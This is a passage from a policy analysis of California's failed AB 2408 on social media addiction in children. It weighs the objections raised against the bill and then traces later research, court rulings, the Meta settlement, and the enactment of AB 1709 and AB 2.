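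A related complaint was that companies could not tell what the bill prohibited. The International Center for Law & Economics (2022), in *AB 2408*, called the difference between addicting users and attracting them "exceedingly blurry". Its summary of the bill describes the parents' class actions, but the objection applies equally to the final version. The bill made the distinction somewhat clearer by including harm in its definition of addiction, but designers would still have had to guess which attractive features would addict some users.

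Goldman thought that companies could not manage this risk. He compared the children on a platform to "eggshell" victims, after the rule that a careless defendant must pay for an entire injury even if the victim was unusually fragile. A platform cannot know in advance which of its millions of young users are vulnerable. This argument applied better to the earlier versions of the bill, which let each injured child claim damages. Under the final text, the case of one unusually vulnerable child would have been weak evidence that the company should have known its design addicted "child users". But cautious lawyers would have noticed that the bill set no minimum number of addicted children.

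Goldman and the coalition both predicted that platforms would respond by barring minors. Cunningham partly conceded the point in March. He said some companies might stop letting children sign up and called that "probably the safest thing to do", though he didn't know whether they would. It isn't clear whether he meant safest for the companies or for the children.

The sponsors' own account of the business suggests that excluding minors would have been expensive. More than 40% of Instagram's users were 22 or younger, according to the Wall Street Journal's reporting on the leak, and Facebook considered growth among the young vital to its revenue. A company that wanted to escape the law by excluding minors would also have had to enforce the ban, since a fifteen-year-old who had lied about their age would still have counted as a child user.

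The Children's Advocacy Institute (CAI) did not generally want minors excluded from social media either. In a June 2026 letter on another bill, it said that it had not typically supported age limits but had changed its mind about age verification.

### Parental choice and the benefits of social media

NetChoice also defended parents' freedom to decide. Huddleston argued that families already had filters, time limits and alerts, and could choose the balance of risks that suited them. Under AB 2408, she wrote, the state would decide at what age a child was ready for technology, and parents who trusted the law to protect their children might supervise them less. CAI answered that parental controls come too late for a child who is already addicted. It compared offering them to a tobacco company handing cigarettes to children and later giving their parents nicotine patches.

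The bill did not set an age at which children could join a platform, so Huddleston's description is inaccurate on that point. But parents would have lost some choice. If a court ordered a platform to turn off autoplay for minors, a parent who wanted it could not have turned it back on by signing a waiver, because the final text made waivers void. She gives no evidence in her letter that parents would become less watchful.

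The opponents had a stronger argument about what teenagers gain from social media. Another coalition, which included the Civil Justice Association of California and the Entertainment Software Association, cited research on friendship, creativity and identity. Teenagers who feel excluded where they live, including ethnic and sexual minorities, often find companionship online that they can't easily find elsewhere. Michael Carter, an academic at California State University, Los Angeles, replied that none of these benefits depends on the techniques most closely associated with addiction.

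Carter's reply is convincing for autoplay, which an isolated teenager hardly needs to make friends. It is less convincing for recommendations, which may be how that teenager finds a sympathetic group at all, or for notifications that someone in the group has written back.

Huddleston feared that the bill would harm services beyond social media. She wrote that Goodreads could not suggest another book, Peloton another workout, or a maths app the next level. The final text was narrower. It would not have covered a maths app without social profiles and connections. Goodreads might have met the definition of a platform, since its members have profiles and friends and its owner, Amazon, is far above the revenue threshold. But its book suggestions would have been unlawful only if they addicted children and Amazon should have known it.

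### Age checks, causation and audits

To treat children differently, platforms would need to know which users were children. Goldman warned that checking everyone's age would produce errors, make access harder for adults and create new privacy and security risks. To avoid repeating the check at every visit, platforms would probably have to link the result to a lasting identity, which would threaten people who rely on anonymity, such as whistleblowers. Huddleston added that companies would need to collect location data to find out which users California law covered.

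AB 2408 did not require age checks. Goldman recognised that a platform could instead change or remove a harmful feature for everyone, and he took this as proof that the bill was really about censoring social media. But for a company that earned a lot from adults' use of the feature, checking ages would have been cheaper. The privacy objection is therefore reasonable as a prediction about some companies' behaviour.

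Oakland Privacy, an anti-surveillance group, appears to have changed sides. The committee's staff listed it as an opponent and the Children's Advocacy Institute later listed it as a supporter, but neither gave a reason. The removal of parents' ability to sue would be a surprising reason, because privacy groups often want individuals to be able to sue. One of the lists may also be wrong.

Goldman illustrated the problem of causation with a gambler who starts at Casino A, moves to Casino B and occasionally visits Casino C, and asked which casino caused the addiction. Many teenagers likewise use several platforms, most of which have infinite scroll. Magid asked a similar question about a child who gains weight by eating both ice cream and potato chips.

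This was a serious problem for a family trying to prove what had happened to one child. Prosecutors might have had an easier task under the final text, because they could have tried to prove a feature's effect across a platform's users. If a company had tested its app with and without infinite scroll, for instance, a difference in problematic use between the two groups would be evidence about that app's design, whatever other apps the teenagers used. However, the bill defined addiction as arising from the use of "one or more" platforms but prohibited addicting children to "the platform", so it is unclear how a court would have treated a teenager who was addicted to scrolling in general.

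Goldman's remaining objection was to the audit defence. He argued that the auditor would in effect be a government-designated censor, because a clean audit was a company's main protection from ruinous penalties. He imagined a newspaper's auditor deciding whether the editors could add a column or change the layout. The comparison overstates the auditor's official role. Under the final text, the government would not have chosen the auditor, and platforms could have gone without the defence or hired a different auditor if they disliked the advice. Goldman himself expected them to choose permissive auditors.

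He was right, however, that the threat of penalties could have made companies change features that a court would have found lawful, because the defence required them to correct even small risks. Stern and Steyer thought this was fair because a company that looked for problems and fixed them quickly would owe no civil penalties.

### What evidence or rulings could settle

Research, court rulings and experience could settle three of these disputes. Researchers could test whether particular designs cause addiction and harm by changing one feature at a time and comparing the results, which the leaked surveys did not do. Appeals courts could decide whether the law can treat notifications, feeds and endless scrolling as products, separately from the speech they carry. Once some platforms face this kind of liability, observers will be able to see whether those platforms make their products safer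 for minors or shut minors out.

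## What has been learned since 2022 on the disputed points

Courts have reached conclusions sooner than researchers on the questions that divided AB 2408's supporters and opponents. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found two companies negligent in designing their platforms, although scientists still can't say which features addict teenagers. Six months later, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that cover much of what the bill was meant to do.

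### Causation

In 2025, the medical journal JAMA published one of the larger studies of addictive use, *Addictive Screen Use Trajectories and Suicidal Behaviors, Suicidal Ideation, and Mental Health in US Youths*, by Yunyu Xiao and colleagues. They followed 4,285 American children for four years from about age 10 and asked about signs of addictive use, such as trying and failing to use social media less. Nearly a third reported increasingly addictive use of social media or phones from about age 11. Children whose addictive use of social media increased were 2.14 times as likely to report suicidal behaviour as children whose addictive use stayed low (95% confidence interval 1.61 to 2.85). Total screen time was not associated with suicidal behaviour.

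These results support AB 2408's choice to define addiction by loss of control rather than by hours. They are weaker evidence that addictive use causes the harm, because depression may come first. The study also did not compare one design with another.

Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood doubt that addiction is as common as people think. For *Overestimates of Social Media Addiction Are Common but Costly* (2025), they surveyed 380 adult Instagram users in the United States. About 18% thought they were at least somewhat addicted, but only 2% had symptoms that put them at risk of addiction. In a second study, of 824 adults, people prompted to think of their use as an addiction felt less in control of it. Haugen thought that Facebook's survey had undercounted the problem. Anderson and Wood's work suggests that self-reports overcount it, though adults may judge themselves differently from fourteen-year-olds.

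Neither study isolates the effect of a design feature, but Andrew Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, did so in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (2023). For three months around the 2020 election, they replaced the recommendation feeds of randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users with chronological feeds. Those users spent substantially less time on the platforms, which is good evidence that a feed's design affects how long people stay. But the participants were adults, and the researchers were studying politics, so they did not measure addiction or harm to mental health.

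Both sides can quote official reviews. In 2023 the US Surgeon General found "ample indicators" that social media could seriously harm children, but also asked for more research, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Injuries to children* (2025). The industry group Chamber of Progress cites a review from the same year by the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine for the view that social media does not cause widespread changes in adolescents' health. Even if that is right, social media could still badly harm a minority of teenagers, which is the kind of harm AB 2408 was aimed at.

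### The addiction trials

In 2022 California's courts grouped hundreds of lawsuits against Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube before Judge Carolyn Kuhl in Los Angeles. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Injuries to children* (2026) summarises her rulings. In October 2023 she held that social media platforms are not "products" under product liability law, but she let the negligence claims proceed. Following *Lemmon v. Snap*, she found that Section 230 did not bar claims about features that allegedly addict children regardless of the content.

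The first test case went to a jury in early 2026. Snap and TikTok settled before the trial. In March the jury found Meta and YouTube liable for negligent design and awarded $6 million. In June Kuhl refused the companies a new trial. She had repeatedly told the jurors not to consider content. She wrote that there was substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed the plaintiff "regardless of any of the content found on that platform", as quoted in Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026).

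The verdict is the best answer so far to Goldman's doubts about whether an addiction can be separated from the posts a user sees, or traced to one of several platforms. The jury had to ignore content, and it held two companies liable in the same case. It may still have been wrong, and instructions to ignore content are hard to follow. Meta expects an appeal court to overturn Kuhl's ruling. No appeal court has considered the case yet, so the verdict doesn't bind other California courts.

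The same week, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay a much larger sum, $375 million. The state's Attorney General had sued Meta under a consumer-protection law for misleading people about the safety of its platforms. The judge rejected Meta's Section 230 defence, and the jury imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, which implies 75,000 violations. Like AB 2408's final text, the law allowed a penalty for each violation. But the case was about what Meta told the public, so it did not test a ban on addictive design.

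States, school districts and families have brought a separate group of cases in federal court. Meta tried to appeal on Section 230 before the first trial. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit dismissed the appeal, holding that Section 230 can be a defence to liability but doesn't give a company immunity from being sued (Law360, *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*). A platform that loses an early ruling on Section 230 may therefore have to face a full trial before it can appeal. The court did not decide whether Section 230 protects addictive features.

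### Is a feed speech?

AB 2408 would also have had to satisfy the First Amendment, and courts have since considered two California laws that raise similar questions. The older law, Wicks's companion bill AB 2273, was enacted in September 2022 as the California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act. It required companies to report on how their online services might harm children, including by exposing them to harmful content, and to plan how to reduce those risks. NetChoice sued, and a federal judge blocked the law in 2023.

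In 2024 the Ninth Circuit upheld the block on the reports AB 2273 required, reasoning that the state was using companies as censors. Goldman had made a similar complaint about AB 2408's auditors, but that bill might have fared better because its audits concerned features, not content. The Ninth Circuit sent the rest of AB 2273 back to the trial judge, who blocked the whole law again in March 2025. California appealed. In September 2026 the state revised its rules for products that children are likely to use, according to the local news site DanvilleSanRamon.

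The second law, SB 976 of 2024, is much closer to AB 2408. It bars platforms from knowingly giving anyone under 18 an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. The law defines an addictive feed as one that selects or ranks users' posts based on information about the person viewing them, and prosecutors do not have to show that the feed addicted anyone. The law also restricts notifications at night and during school hours, according to the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs landmark bill to protect kids from social media addiction* (2024).

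NetChoice challenged this law too. At the end of 2024 a federal judge in San Jose blocked the default limits on notifications but let the rules on feeds stand. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit largely agreed, though it blocked a separate rule on hiding the number of "likes" from children. It also held that NetChoice, as a trade association, could not argue the case for each of its members, because a court would have to examine each company's feed to see whether it expresses the platform's own message or mostly reflects what users want.

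The judge blocked the rule about when notifications arrive and allowed the rule about which posts a child sees. In 2022 one might have expected the reverse, because the timing of notifications looks easier to separate from speech than the selection of posts.

Meta, Google and TikTok then sued individually. In *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, the same judge, Davila (2026), refused on 5 August to block the feed rules. The companies had argued that their feeds convey a message to users, something like "we think you will find this interesting". Davila answered that their algorithms predict what will keep people engaged without understanding what the posts mean. He called the result "merely a mirror" of users' own perceived interests. The companies replied that their employees design the systems and choose what to optimise, but he did not think this made the feeds expressive.

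Calvert (2026), in *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, criticised Davila's decision as a blow to the platforms' rights and said it would make it harder for minors to find lawful content that they seem to enjoy. The ruling is preliminary, since Davila decided only that the companies had not shown they were likely to win. He turned them down again later that month, and in September they asked the appeals court to block the law (MediaPost, *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations*, 2026).

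Davila's reasoning is hard to reconcile with another recent defeat for the platforms. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a ten-year-old girl died after TikTok recommended a video of a choking "challenge" to her. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia, allowed her mother to sue. It held that Section 230 did not apply because the recommendation was TikTok's own expression and not merely someone else's information.

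The platforms lost both cases, but on opposite theories. Section 230 protects companies that distribute other people's posts, so it offers little protection if a feed is the company's own expression, though the First Amendment may then offer a lot. If a feed only passes on what users seem to want, the company has a stronger claim under Section 230 but a weak one under the First Amendment. California would need the higher courts to take a position in between, probably that choosing posts to maximise engagement is the company's own conduct but isn't speech. No court with nationwide authority has said so.

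### The Meta settlement

The states' federal case against Meta went to trial on 18 August 2026 and ended in a proposed settlement eight days later. California's claims included one under the Unfair Competition Law, the statute that AB 2408's final version relied on. California would receive $1.5 billion to $2.1 billion over ten years, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026) reports that Meta would pay all the states combined at least $12.1 billion, plus another $5 billion if other large platforms adopt similar protections.

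Prosecutors therefore obtained billions of dollars without AB 2408. This weakens the case that they needed a new law, although the deal took 51 attorneys general working together and came nearly three years after the lawsuit. A settlement also sets no precedent, and this one still needed a judge's approval when Bonta announced it.

The design changes would apply to users under 18 on Facebook and Instagram:

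| Feature | What Meta agreed to |
|---|---|
| Daily use | A limit of two hours, which only a parent can lift |
| Night-time use | A block from midnight to 6am, which only a parent can lift |
| Notifications | Off by default from 10pm to 7am and during school hours |
| Likes and reactions | No display of the numbers |
| Filters | None that imitate cosmetic procedures |
| Feed | An option to switch off personalisation |

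Two of these terms, those on notifications and likes, resemble parts of SB 976 that the courts had blocked. A company can agree to limits that the state might not be allowed to impose. The agreement also provides for an independent auditor who can take concerns to the attorneys general, whereas AB 2408 would have let a platform audit itself.

The settlement does less to restrict the feed. Teenagers could choose one that isn't personalised, but the default would not change, and Bonta's summary does not mention autoplay or infinite scroll. If the recommendation feed is what keeps children on the app, the time limits may be the most important part of the agreement.

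### Safer products or exclusion

Opponents of AB 2408 predicted that platforms facing this kind of liability would shut minors out, but Meta has not done so. In 2024, with lawsuits pending, it moved teenagers on Instagram to "Teen Accounts", which are private by default and mute notifications at night. The 2026 settlement is also based on teenagers staying, though it requires Meta to do more to find and remove children under 13. Meta is only one very large company, however, and a smaller platform with fewer young users might find it cheaper to exclude them.

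Governments have been more willing than companies to keep children off social media. In December 2025, Australia barred under-16s from holding accounts on the main platforms. Platforms closed 4.7 million accounts as a result, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Covered platforms* (2026).

California nearly followed with AB 1709, by Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal, which began as a ban on accounts for under-16s. The version the Senate Judiciary Committee considered on 30 June 2026 still barred them from platforms with addictive feeds. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026), a privacy advocacy group, says it worked with lawmakers to preserve young people's access. The amended bill passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 78 to 0 on 31 August, and Newsom signed it on 10 September.

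The final law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1709* (2026), prohibits platforms from providing addictive feeds or autoplay to users under 16. The Attorney General can add other features to the list. A platform may keep its under-16 users if it gives them a version without those features. Otherwise it must delete their accounts and personal information. Common Sense Media, which backed AB 1709, said companies must design for children's safety "or they cannot offer them to children".

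AB 1709 avoids some of AB 2408's difficulties by naming the features it forbids. A company doesn't have to guess which of its designs might addict someone, and prosecutors don't have to prove that any particular child became addicted. The bill also makes clear how to count penalties, which are up to $25,000 per affected minor for a negligent violation and $50,000 for a knowing one. A platform that gave 10,000 children a forbidden feed would face a maximum of $250 million if it was negligent and $500 million if it acted knowingly.

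Goldman's warning about age checks has largely come true. A platform must verify a user's age, normally through a signal from the phone's operating system or app store, before showing them an addictive feature. Adults will therefore have to be checked too, although the signal should reveal less about them than sending a copy of their passport to every app would.

Google, Meta and TikTok filed separate lawsuits against the law on 4 November. The Dispute Index's *Google, Meta and TikTok challenge California's under-16 feed and autoplay limits* (2026) summarises their arguments. Google emphasises parents' right to choose, Meta its editorial discretion, and TikTok the need to redesign its service for younger users. Google also argues that Section 230 overrides the limits on both feeds and autoplay. If the law survives, whether the companies offer under-16s a plainer service or none at all will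 directly test the opponents' prediction.

### From AB 2408 to AB 2

The idea of making platforms pay for harm to children took four more years to become law. Senator Nancy Skinner's SB 287 of 2023 would have made platforms liable for harmful designs, with an audit defence like AB 2408's, but the Senate Appropriations Committee held the bill. Her next attempt that year, SB 680, stalled in the Assembly Appropriations Committee.

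In 2024 Lowenthal tried a simpler bill, AB 3172, which left negligence law unchanged and only raised the damages a platform would owe for negligently injuring a child. Senate Appropriations then rewrote it so that only public prosecutors could enforce it, and only against knowing and willful failures of care. As in 2022, removing families' claims did not save the bill, which died without a vote on the Senate floor.

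Lowenthal reintroduced the original version as AB 2. Common Sense Media sponsored it, at first with the Los Angeles County Office of Education. CAI supported the bill this time rather than sponsoring it. In its letter, CAI quoted a former chair of the Orange County Republican Party, who had written that companies could avoid liability under the 2024 bill simply by taking reasonable care not to harm children.

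The Senate Appropriations Committee also placed AB 2 on its suspense file, on 3 August 2026, but released it ten days later. The full Senate passed it 37 to 0 on 27 August, the day after the Meta settlement, and the Assembly agreed to the Senate's changes 73 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2* (2026). The Los Angeles verdict probably helped, because it was harder to call platform liability speculative after a jury had imposed it under existing law.

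The final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 2* (2026), differs from AB 2408 in most respects:

| | AB 2408, final version | AB 2, as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Main rule | A new ban on designs that addict children | Higher damages under existing negligence law |
| Harm covered | Addiction | Any injury to a child that negligence causes |
| Who can sue | Public prosecutors | Injured children |
| Amount | Up to $2,500 per violation, plus up to $250,000 if knowing and willful | $5,000 per violation up to $1 million per child, or three times the child's actual damages if that is more |
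| Audit defence | Yes | No |
| Expiry | None | 1 January 2035 |

Both bills apply only to platforms with more than $100 million in yearly revenue. Like the older bill, AB 2 does not define a violation. If a child has $50,000 in therapy bills and other losses, three times that amount is $150,000, but a court that counted 40 violations at $5,000 each would award $200,000.

AB 2's findings adopt the argument of AB 2408's sponsors that platforms already owe ordinary care, but the law doesn't establish that addicting a child is negligent, so each family still has to prove negligence in court. Section 230 also applies as before. TechNet and its allies warned that the damages would drive companies to exclude teenagers or give them a "heavily sanitized" service, much as they had warned in 2022. The law does not cover any case that was pending on or before 1 January 2027, so families who are already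 suing can't claim the higher damages, and it will take time to learn whether the warning was right.
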